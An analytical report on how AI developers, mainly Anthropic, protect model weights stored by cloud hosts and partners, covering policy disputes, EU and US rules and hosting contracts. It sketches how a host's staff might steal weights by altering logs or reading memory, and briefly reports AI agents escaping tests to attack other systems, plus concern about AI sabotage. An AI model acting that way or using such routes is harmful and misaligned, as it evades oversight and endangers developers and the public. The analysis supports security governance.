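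| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | None named |
| Network segmentation | Logical separation |
| Central monitoring that flags unusual activity | Audit logging |
| Sensitive operations fail if they come from unapproved networks | None named |

The limit on outgoing data is probably the most important of the six controls with no named counterpart. The weights are so large that slowing down the copying forces a thief to stay undetected for much longer. Anthropic may be able to set this limit itself when it runs the model on rented machines, but in Bedrock, AWS would have to set it.

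The storage restriction depends on the host in a different way, because Anthropic enforces it through the cloud provider's policy tools. These can stop an Anthropic employee, or an intruder who has taken over an Anthropic account, from saving the weights in the wrong place. They are less likely to stop someone who controls the tools, such as an administrator at the host.

The full report may contain more about partners. Anthropic removed the whole appendix before the one on weight security and some details about the second-employee rule, citing public safety. Version 3.4 also allows it to redact details about organizations it works with. An outside reviewer who read the full text could see whether Anthropic had assessed its hosts, but Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require an external review.

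Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" partly because it judged that most attackers would find it very hard to steal the weights. That is true only if partners also protect their copies well, and Anthropic makes no separate case for this in the public version's weight-security appendix.

Anthropic explains much more clearly how it checks partners' safeguards against misuse. It regularly sends identical test prompts to its models on AWS, Google's cloud and its own service, and verifies that its filters block the same content on each. It also periodically inventories its deployed models to see whether its protections still apply. A customer with accounts on several platforms could probably run a small version of the prompt test, if the terms of service allowed it. Customers can't test weight security this way, because a model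 gives the same answers whether or not someone has stolen a copy.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. It covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that the appendix on weight security has the same ten controls as in February and still leaves sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques out of scope. According to the blogger, Anthropic acknowledges that neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

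The blogger also reports that Anthropic expects attackers to have more openings as it adds computing capacity from providers with "uneven security maturity". The quoted words are the blogger's and may not be Anthropic's. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic recognizes that some of its hosts are less secure than others. All of them could still meet ASL-3, some by a wider margin than others, but the differences make the lack of a public assessment for each host more important.

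Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls in the August report, then redacted the caveats without identifying which six controls had them. Its February list of controls had only one visible redaction. The company may have found more exceptions, or may have documented them more carefully. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the caveats concern partners.

Two incidents in the August report involved outside vendors. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. ai.rud.is reports that the key gave them access to models including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They did not get any weights.

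The other incident lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, vendors' staff who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that block dangerous biological information. About 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the model in this way. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

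These vendors used the models without holding the weights, so neither incident shows that a host was insecure. But the filter failure shows that a company can apply a safeguard inconsistently for almost a year without noticing, even when it controls the filter. It would probably have more trouble detecting a missing control on a partner's machines.

After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tightened one set of rules for partners by setting requirements they must meet before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards. These requirements concern how partners run the models, and Anthropic doesn't indicate that they apply to stored copies of the weights.

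### Hosts that also develop models

Anthropic's wording may not reflect other developers' policies. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar" frameworks within months of its first policy, in 2023, but two frameworks can both require stronger protections for more capable models and still treat partners differently. Only the frameworks themselves would show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has a comparable clause, whether partners must meet the same security level, and who checks that they do.

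Amazon, Microsoft and Google host or serve Claude and also develop their own models. If a host's framework covers only the models it develops, it doesn't commit the host to protecting Claude's weights in the same data center. Some of the host's security work would still benefit Anthropic, because better guards and network security help every tenant. Other measures protect only a particular model. If Google required two employees to approve access to Gemini's weights, for example, that rule would not automatically apply to Claude's weights on Google's machines.

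A host's security requirements may also take effect too late. Under a framework like Anthropic's, stronger protections become mandatory when the company's own model reaches a dangerous capability. A host with such a framework might decide that none of its own models has reached that point while it stores a more capable model for another developer. The framework would then require only baseline security, even though the other developer considers the stored weights dangerous. The developer can avoid this with a contract that ties the host's security obligations to the developer's own assessment of the model.

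## Does a promised security level cover the cloud host's own staff?

A cloud host's employees help guard a developer's weights, but some may also be well placed to steal them. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Habryka, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to protect its models from such people and probably wasn't doing so. Two people from Anthropic replied, and much of the exchange was about what Anthropic meant by "insider".

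### The argument in five steps

Habryka was writing about version 2.2 of the policy, which was then in force. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. This covers any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights run in many of these companies' ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of the companies ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
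4. A competent team with that access could probably extract the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not meeting its standard.

Habryka didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless. His complaint was that it had made a specific written promise and was doing something else.

### Could a host's team get the weights?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. This rules out a lower standard for hosts, but it doesn't answer the argument, because Anthropic could apply one standard everywhere and still exclude each host's executives from the threats it covers. Habryka asked whether Anthropic was confident that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton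 answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment to the policy dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record.

Habryka inferred that the weights run in the hosts' data centers because Amazon and Google offered Claude in many cloud regions and Microsoft had announced that it would offer Claude too. Nobody from Anthropic disputed this. Availability alone doesn't prove it, but Anthropic now runs Claude on Microsoft's machines under the "Hosted on Azure" option. Habryka was guessing when he called the data centers ordinary. He doubted that Anthropic could see the cameras or get tamper-proof records of who had entered, and Clinton said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

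The executive's backing matters because the host runs many of the controls. The insider-threat protections that Anthropic requires of partners could catch a technician who tries to copy and sell the weights, but they would do less against the managers who oversee those protections. Habryka suggested that a team with an executive's backing could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.

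Habryka attributes the second reply from Anthropic to "Holden", apparently Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee. Karnofsky doubted that the hosts have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. A critic on Twitter added that the theft would be a felony and could send executives to prison.

Habryka agreed that the scenario was unlikely. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The second figure does not estimate whether an attempt would succeed. He expected a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and he took the Volkswagen case as evidence that large companies sometimes run such risks.

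He also described conditions under which a theft might pay. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's market value depended on having the best model, stealing the weights raised its chance of having it by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught was 10 percent. The expected gain would be 3 percent of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10), so the theft would pay unless getting caught cost Microsoft more than 30 percent of its value. The calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which may deter executives more than a fall in the share price would.

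The exchange didn't resolve the fourth step, the technical claim that someone with physical access could get a usable copy. Habryka argued that it is extremely hard to stop someone with unlimited access to a machine from reading its memory. He cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which recommends protections that he said most data centers lack. Critics replied that hosts can compensate with other controls, and that AWS designs its servers so that its own staff can't read customers' data. Karnofsky guessed, though not confidently, that people who can log in to the machines but have no permission to access the weights would find it quite difficult to extract them. Nobody cited a test on a machine running Claude.

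### Who is an insider?

If Anthropic's security promise excludes the cloud hosts' staff, Anthropic could comply even if those staff were able to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains two exclusions that might apply to them.

Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Habryka objected that a host's team wouldn't need such an attack. That objection is weak because the exclusion depends on what a group can do, not on the method it chooses. He also argued that if Amazon and Google counted among these groups, so would far more than ten other organizations. This argument is more persuasive, but Anthropic gave only an approximate number and named no groups. Neither of Anthropic's replies relied on this exclusion.

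They relied on the exclusion of insiders, which Anthropic had widened on May 14, 2025. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On its policy page, Anthropic describes the change as a minor revision that amended a footnote.

The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. The distinction doesn't depend on technical skill. Anthropic still promised robust controls against basic insiders. But the footnote doesn't define "insider" itself, so it doesn't settle whether an insider has to work for Anthropic.

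The exchange produced at least three readings:

| Who can be a sophisticated insider | Which of the host's staff the promise excludes |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people who can reach systems that process the weights | None |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights themselves | The few, if any, whom Anthropic or the host has authorized |
| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights | Potentially many technicians, administrators and executives |

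The text of the policy favors the first reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers in scope. In explaining the amendment, it referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". In its non-binding plans from October 2024, it also discussed insider risk in connection with employees' access. Habryka said he had consulted roughly 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and had met nobody outside Anthropic who found the company's reading natural. This was an informal poll by someone who had already taken a side. He also asked chatbots, which agreed with him, but that adds little.

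Karnofsky defended a broader meaning by citing the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose definition is based on authorized access to an organization's resources and so can include contractors and vendors. He argued that people with authorized access pose similar security problems whoever employs them, and that a company has its own reasons to vet them and limit their number. But the definition is hard to apply to rented machines. Amazon authorizes its technicians to enter its own data centers, and it is unclear whether this gives them authorized access to Anthropic's resources.

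RAND's 2024 report on securing weights also doesn't make clear whether insiders include the cloud host's staff. A participant in the thread found that the report describes SL3 as reducing insider threats "(e.g., company employees)", which could include other people. Almost everywhere else, the report mentions only employees when it discusses insiders.

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Nobody supplied a count to support either figure. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and that people inside Anthropic would outnumber the outsiders covered by the definition. Habryka answered that he was counting people who could reach the machines, since a thief doesn't need authorization.

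Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights. The footnote refers instead to access to "systems that process model weights", and he couldn't explain the wording even after asking around.

His clarification makes the exclusion much narrower. A technician who can open a server but has no authorized access to the weights no longer counts as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise covers an attack by that technician. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. It remained unclear whether the promise covered attacks by executives, because he didn't say whether any of them had authorized access. Habryka's estimate of the number of people with both motive and opportunity fell to hundreds,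 or perhaps only tens.

### Did Anthropic break its policy?

If "sophisticated insider" covers everyone who can reach the machines, the scenario was out of scope and Anthropic didn't break its promise by failing to stop it. On either of the other readings, whether Anthropic broke its promise depends mainly on whether a host's team could extract the weights. Doubts about the host's motive don't help Anthropic much, because the promise covered corporate espionage teams whether or not they were likely to attack, and a rival AI company has more use for Claude's weights than most companies do.

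Habryka's conclusion also depends on how demanding the promise was. Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", which doesn't require protection against every team in every listed group. Anthropic could argue that it met this standard even if three unusually well-placed companies could get past its defenses. But those companies hold or host the weights, so excluding them would leave a large gap in a promise about corporate espionage.

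Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on the safeguards. Where the policy's wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of either of them and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Anthropic could therefore have followed its procedures while adopting a reading that few outsiders shared.

To establish a violation, an outsider would need the internal safeguards report and Anthropic's documentation of how models in partners' environments met the standard. Habryka's claim of a probable violation rests on his technical judgment and his reading of "insider". The public evidence supports only the conclusion that Anthropic hasn't shown it met the standard as many outsiders understood it.

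### How large is the risk?

Whether Anthropic kept its promise is a separate question from how much risk remained. Anthropic justified the May 2025 amendment by pointing to the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that a model might help novices make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic reasoned that this danger involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of requests) than from stolen weights. The second concerned AI systems that could automate an entry-level researcher's work. There Anthropic was worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require stolen weights.

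This reasoning is fairly strong for a theft by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A company that stole Claude to improve its own models would want to keep the copy secret and would have no reason to give it to terrorists. Karnofsky similarly said that his main concern at that level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups. A theft by a host would be more likely to damage Anthropic's business and the balance between competing developers.

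The reasoning is weaker for a host's employee who acts on behalf of an outsider. A criminal group could bribe an administrator or steal the administrator's login, then sell the weights to anyone. One participant in the thread doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime if it excluded a large share of technical employees, because criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. A broad exclusion could therefore undermine Anthropic's remaining promise to protect the weights from outsiders.

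Karnofsky also limited his reassurance to the models of the time and said the risk could become significant at higher capabilities. For AI that could automate research in areas such as weapons development or AI itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" wouldn't gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. This recommendation doesn't bind Anthropic.

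### Did readers know what Anthropic had excluded?

Readers could see that Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders, but not whether this included a host's staff. Habryka was 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would prefer his interpretation, and Karnofsky remained unconvinced. But if Karnofsky, who was defending the policy, had understood the footnote differently from its literal wording, readers had no reliable way to work out what Anthropic meant.

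Habryka suggested that Anthropic explicitly exclude the major computing providers, which he thought was the best option. Failing that, it could replace the word "insider" or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would advocate for clarifying or revising the policy in its next version. He added that the policy was probably too specific, since it was hard to know in advance which measures would reduce risk most.

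The next version, 3.0, was a rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite welcomed the removal of some old requirements that they believed had distorted Anthropic's safety efforts. Version 3.4 does not list the attackers in scope or define "insider".

Anthropic uses "insider" more loosely in version 3.4. It refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", so an insider needn't be an employee, and elsewhere it counts AI systems as insiders. The measures it recommends against insiders would restrict "employees and contractors", including the chief executive, but it doesn't mention a host's staff. The change log repeats the May 2025 explanation about the small number of employees without correcting or expanding it.

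The later versions therefore did not settle whether the promise covers a host's staff. The question still affects current models, because Anthropic has kept ASL-3 and, reportedly, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could clarify whether a host's technicians, administrators and executives count as insiders, and what kind of access makes them sophisticated, without revealing anything about a particular partnership.

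## What do the EU Code of Practice and other rules require of weights held by third parties?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". These are frontier models whose harms could spread widely across the EU. The article doesn't mention cloud hosts, serving partners or licensees, so whether the duty covers their copies is open to interpretation.

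Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out which attackers a developer must plan for and which protections it should use.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and others must show it in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. In a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, the chapter's chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown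 University, called the chapter a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations outside Europe.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the EU Code of Practice as developers, not as hosts. Signatories commit to protecting "their models", so Amazon's signature most naturally covers the models it develops and not the copies of Anthropic's Claude in Bedrock. If the Code covers those copies, Anthropic is accountable for them.

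### What Commitment 6 requires

In Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity "for their models and their physical infrastructure" throughout a model's life. The promise ends only when the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. It is meant to keep the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release acceptable.

Under Measure 6.1, each developer sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. The goal must cover insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the developer expects. A non-state external threat is an operation by the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These attackers have substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the target organization. This closely matches the crime syndicate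 in RAND's SL3, so the Code's minimum against outsiders is about SL3. The Code covers state attackers only as "other expected threat actors", which leaves much to the developer's judgment.

Measure 6.2 requires developers to meet the Security Goal by implementing the protections listed in the Code's Appendix 4. Each entry pairs an objective with a method. A developer may use a different method that achieves the same objective, for example because its infrastructure differs. It may also introduce the protections in stages as its models become more capable.

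This flexibility means a host doesn't have to copy the developer's system if its own controls do the same job, which is close to what Anthropic meant when it asked partners for "equivalent" controls. But the Code lets someone outside the two companies challenge the judgment that the controls are equivalent. Developers must justify each substitution in a Model Report, describe how their protections meet the Security Goal, and compare them with relevant guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act for these models, gets the Model Report without redactions unless national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary.

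Appendix 4.2 contains the protections that apply most directly to stored copies. The last column of the table is inferred, because the Code doesn't explain how any of these protections would work at a partner.

| Objective | Listed method | What it would take at a partner (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the weights | The partner reports where each copy is, and when it makes or deletes one |
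| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on every device that stores the weights, with alerts | The partner runs the alerts and passes them on |
| Protect weights in transit and in storage | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip) | The two companies agree on who controls the keys |
| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't keep its contents | The partner's serving software works this way |
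| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", with attestation | The partner has suitable hardware |
| Prevent unauthorized physical access | Entry to data centers for required personnel only, with regular inspections | The partner or its landlord controls the doors |

The registry would be new for some partnerships. Anthropic can't access the accounts that AWS uses for Bedrock, so AWS would have to tell it which regions have a copy of Claude. A registry doesn't prevent theft by itself, but without one a developer can't know which sites to inspect or whether a former partner has deleted every copy.

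The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so "as appropriate" doesn't mean that developers may skip confidential computing whenever they like. A developer could argue that the technology isn't yet suitable for its largest models. It would be harder to argue that the protection is unnecessary on a partner's machines, where people who don't work for the developer control the hardware.

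### Does "unreleased" exclude models already on sale?

Appendix 4.2 of the Code and the related rules on software access protect only "unreleased model parameters", and the Code's glossary doesn't define "unreleased". If a model counts as released once customers can use it, these protections end on launch day, when the partners serving the model start using their copies heavily.

The drafters probably used "unreleased" to mean "not published", since Commitment 6 runs until the weights are available for public download. The weights of Claude and Gemini are unreleased in this sense, however many people use the models. Giving a copy to a licensee doesn't publish the weights either. The appendix also supports this reading, because it covers weights "while in use" and suggests limiting the rate of a model's output, which makes most sense for a model that is already serving users.

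A Commission official's remark also suggests that "unreleased" in the Code doesn't mean "not yet on sale". Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, and the official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. If "unreleased" meant "not yet on sale", the Code's most detailed protections for weights would apply mainly when the Commission doesn't plan to enforce them. However, the official was talking about AI agents that broke out of tests, not about stored weights.

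### Does the duty follow the weights?

Even if the Code protects models in commercial use, its text can be read as protecting only the copies on a developer's own systems or as also protecting copies held elsewhere.

On the broader reading, the duty applies wherever the developer sends the weights. The registry covers "all devices and locations", and the rule on physical access covers "systems hosting model parameters" without specifying whose systems. Developers rent much of their computing power, so a rule about data centers would achieve little if it applied only to buildings they own. "Their physical infrastructure" could mean the signatories' infrastructure or the models', but the Act refers to the infrastructure "of the model". Samwald and colleagues also say to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, and a thief who copies the weights from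 a partner can do as much damage as one who copies them from the developer.

On the narrower reading, the duty covers only the signatory's own systems. The Code has no flow-down clause like the one in US defense contracts, and nothing in it requires a developer to put security terms in a partner's contract. Its recital on cooperation doesn't mention cloud hosts, and it mentions licensees only as partners in assessing and reducing risk, which may involve agreements to share information. The drafters did require independent evaluators to have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place", and they could have added the same condition for hosts and licensees.

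The rules on staff fit the narrower reading best. Developers must run background checks on "employees and contractors" who have access to unreleased weights, or might reasonably get it. The stated aim is to stop hostile people from getting "work-related access with the Signatory". A technician who applies to a cloud company isn't seeking work with the developer. But the chapter makes evaluators' access to models subject to the same rule, which suggests that it can cover people employed by another organization.

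The broader reading is more persuasive for the objectives, but the narrower one is more persuasive for some of the listed methods. A developer can't run background checks on every technician at Amazon, but Measure 6.2 lets it rely on Amazon's own vetting if that achieves the same objective. The developer would remain responsible for the result and would need a contract to ensure it. A US defense contractor that must "require and ensure" its cloud provider's security is in roughly the same position, except that the defense clause makes the duty explicit.

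### Who counts as an insider under the Code?

The dispute over Anthropic's policy was partly about whether insiders include a host's staff. The Code's glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources", and includes accidental leaks. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated their target. The definition depends on access rather than employment, much like the US government definition that Karnofsky cited in the dispute.

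A host's administrator who can reach the machines that run a model probably fits this definition, though it's unclear which organization's resources count. If only the developer's own resources do, the administrator is neither an insider under this definition nor a non-state external threat, because those external attackers have no existing access to the target. Only the open-ended category of other expected attackers would remain, and a developer could say that it didn't expect an attack from its own host.

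A technician at a serving partner could copy the weights to a portable drive and sell them. The buyer would have the model whether or not the developer's duty covers weights on the partner's systems. If it does, the AI Office can ask the developer why no alert went off when someone copied the weights to an unmanaged device. If it covers only the developer's own systems, the developer can answer that its registry was accurate and its alerts worked.

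Anthropic signed the Code, which requires a Security Goal that includes insider threats, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded sophisticated insiders. These don't necessarily conflict, because the Code doesn't specify how capable an insider the defenses must stop, and ASL-3 still covered basic insiders, who can't get access to systems that process the weights. However, the Code's examples of insiders include senior managers and senior researchers, some of whom would have that access. A Security Goal that excluded all of them would be hard to reconcile with the text.

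### When a better model is free to download

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The logic is that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free.

The exemption can therefore end the Code's security requirements for a partner's copy even if security practices stay the same. A licensee might sign a contract for a model that is then at the frontier. If an open model overtakes it two years later, Commitment 6 would no longer require the developer to protect the licensee's copy. Any security terms in the contract would still apply, since they don't depend on the Code.

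It is less clear what "inferior" means when two models have different strengths, and the Code doesn't set out a test for this. A closed model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. Since the commitment exists to reduce systemic risk, a careful developer would claim the exemption only if the open model were at least as capable in every area where a model could cause serious harm.

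### How soon must a developer report a theft?

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, except in exceptional circumstances, even if they have only good reason to suspect one. These breaches include the exfiltration of weights, which the Code defines as access to weights, or their transfer "from their secure storage", by an unauthorized actor or by the model itself. The definition doesn't limit the storage to the developer's own, so a theft from a partner should count.

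The initial report must describe what happened, the harm and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five days start when the developer learns that its model is involved, even if a partner knew earlier. If a host discovers a theft on June 1 and tells the developer on June 20, the developer can report on June 25 and still be on time. The Code asks developers to tell outside parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents, but it doesn't require hosts to use them. A developer that wants to hear sooner has to put a deadline in the contract. US defense suppliers, by contrast, report directly to the government within 72 hours.

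### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it in the EU and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), whichever is higher (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. The earlier date is more plausible because August 29 was a Saturday. One group of requests concerned copyright and training data, and the other concerned safety and security, including how developers protect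 their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks".

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had sent its safety requests to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

The Commission hasn't published the requests, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked about copies held by partners. A question about physical risks could easily involve those copies, since a full answer would have to cover the data centers where the model runs. The Commission can also demand any documents it needs to check compliance, presumably including the registry of stored copies. Under the powers Mondaq describes, these requests go to the model's provider, so the AI Office could ask Anthropic how AWS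 protects Claude but would probably have to rely on Anthropic to get the answer from AWS.

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. These incidents did not involve the theft of weights from a partner, but they suggest a problem for the five-day rule, because a developer that can miss an incident in its own tests will probably find it harder to spot one at another company.

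In October, Punto Informatico described the Commission's questions as an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, telling ECO that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. The AI Office was still analyzing the replies to its August requests. A request for information can't settle whether the Code covers partners' copies, but the AI Office may settle this if it finds a developer's answer inadequate.

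### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. The largest frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The "external parties" are people who might steal or alter the weights, not partners with security duties of their own. A developer could meet the requirement by describing either strong or weak protections for partners' copies, as long as the description is true and the developer acts on it.

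SB 53 does not define "unreleased" and has no equivalent of the Code's rule that protection lasts until publication or deletion. This makes it easier in California than in the EU to argue that the duty ends when a model goes on sale. The reporting rule is also narrower, because a developer must report unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal group stole a complete copy from a partner and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California under that rule.

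By contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe their protections for frontier models "within the large developer's control". That wording would have given developers a good argument for leaving out copies in a partner's accounts, and a weaker one for leaving out copies they run themselves on rented machines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so California's wording is probably the better guide to what developers must do in New York.

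The reach of Illinois' SB 315 also depends on whether it covers weights already in commercial use and whether a developer is responsible for copies on other companies' machines. State audit duties are a separate issue, because an auditor can check only whether the developer has done what it promised.

### The US rule for data centers abroad

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to set security conditions for the places that hold weights. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, extended export controls from advanced chips to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. Like the EU Code, the rule did not cover openly published weights or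 closed models less powerful than the best open one.

The exceptions came with security conditions for the facilities that would store the weights. Data-center operators could also apply for a standing approval to import large numbers of advanced chips, in return for meeting security and reporting requirements. An operator that broke the conditions risked losing access to the chips its business depended on.

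The rule also avoided the main uncertainty in the EU Code. It attached conditions to the transfer of the weights and to the facility that received them, so nobody would have had to decide whether a foreign data center was part of the developer's own infrastructure.

The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so there is no record of how well the conditions would have worked or how many operators would have accepted them. Even in force, the rule would have covered exports, not copies that a US developer placed with a US host.

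## What do the contracts with hosts, serving partners and licensees contain?

US securities rules require listed companies to publish their most important contracts, so at least two agreements between AI developers and a cloud host are public. The host is CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips in its data centers. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023, and its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI from May 2025. Both set general terms, and separate order forms specify each purchase. An order form overrides the general terms where the two conflict, so it may contain stricter security terms.

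OpenAI's contract is a better guide than Meta's to the terms for closed weights. CoreWeave (2025) announced in September that an expanded deal would support the training of OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models, which requires having their weights on CoreWeave's machines. Meta was openly publishing the weights of its main models in 2023, so it probably had less reason to negotiate hard for protection against theft.

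The filed contract may cover only part of OpenAI's business with CoreWeave. The companies announced a deal worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, then expanded it by up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September. A CoreWeave loan document republished by Boardroom Alpha, a financial research site, refers to a different master agreement with OpenAI, dated March 7, 2025. The March deal, the largest of the three, probably falls under that agreement, whose security terms could be stricter or looser than those in the filed contract.

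CoreWeave redacted many of the figures that matter most for security, including the limits on what it would have to pay after a breach and its deadlines for reporting one. It also redacted the names of the subcontractors that OpenAI had approved. Each contract has an exhibit called "Security Standards", which probably contains the most detailed duties, but CoreWeave filed only the title. OpenAI had some say in what CoreWeave disclosed, because CoreWeave needed its consent to file the contract.

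The main text of the OpenAI contract contains one clue about the missing exhibit, a term that allows OpenAI to ask CoreWeave to suspend the service. OpenAI could presumably use this as an emergency stop during a break-in. Other terms that seem to be missing from the contracts may also be in an exhibit or an order form.

### Who secures what on a rented machine?

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. The company secures the building, the hardware and any software it runs, while the customer secures whatever the customer installs, along with its own passwords and settings. A customer who rents a bare server therefore has far more to secure than one who uses a finished application.

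OpenAI rents "bare metal", meaning physical servers on which it runs its own software. Its contract with CoreWeave makes OpenAI "solely responsible for securing the Customer Environment" and the data there, except where CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the Security Standards. For example, OpenAI is responsible if a thief gets in with an OpenAI engineer's password, but CoreWeave is responsible if the thief gets in because a guard ignored a badge check that the standards require.

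In a third, harder case, the thief exploits an unknown hardware flaw on a machine that CoreWeave owns and maintains. CoreWeave may have met every standard, and OpenAI would then bear the loss even though it had no control over the hardware. How much of the risk the host takes on therefore depends on the wording of the standards, which isn't public.

The visible text of the two contracts doesn't mention model weights. Weights fall under "Processed Customer Data", which covers any file that the customer uploads, creates or stores, so they get the same basic protection as any other customer file. This is partly because CoreWeave has promised not to look at OpenAI's data, so it can't sort the files by how dangerous they would be if stolen or leaked.

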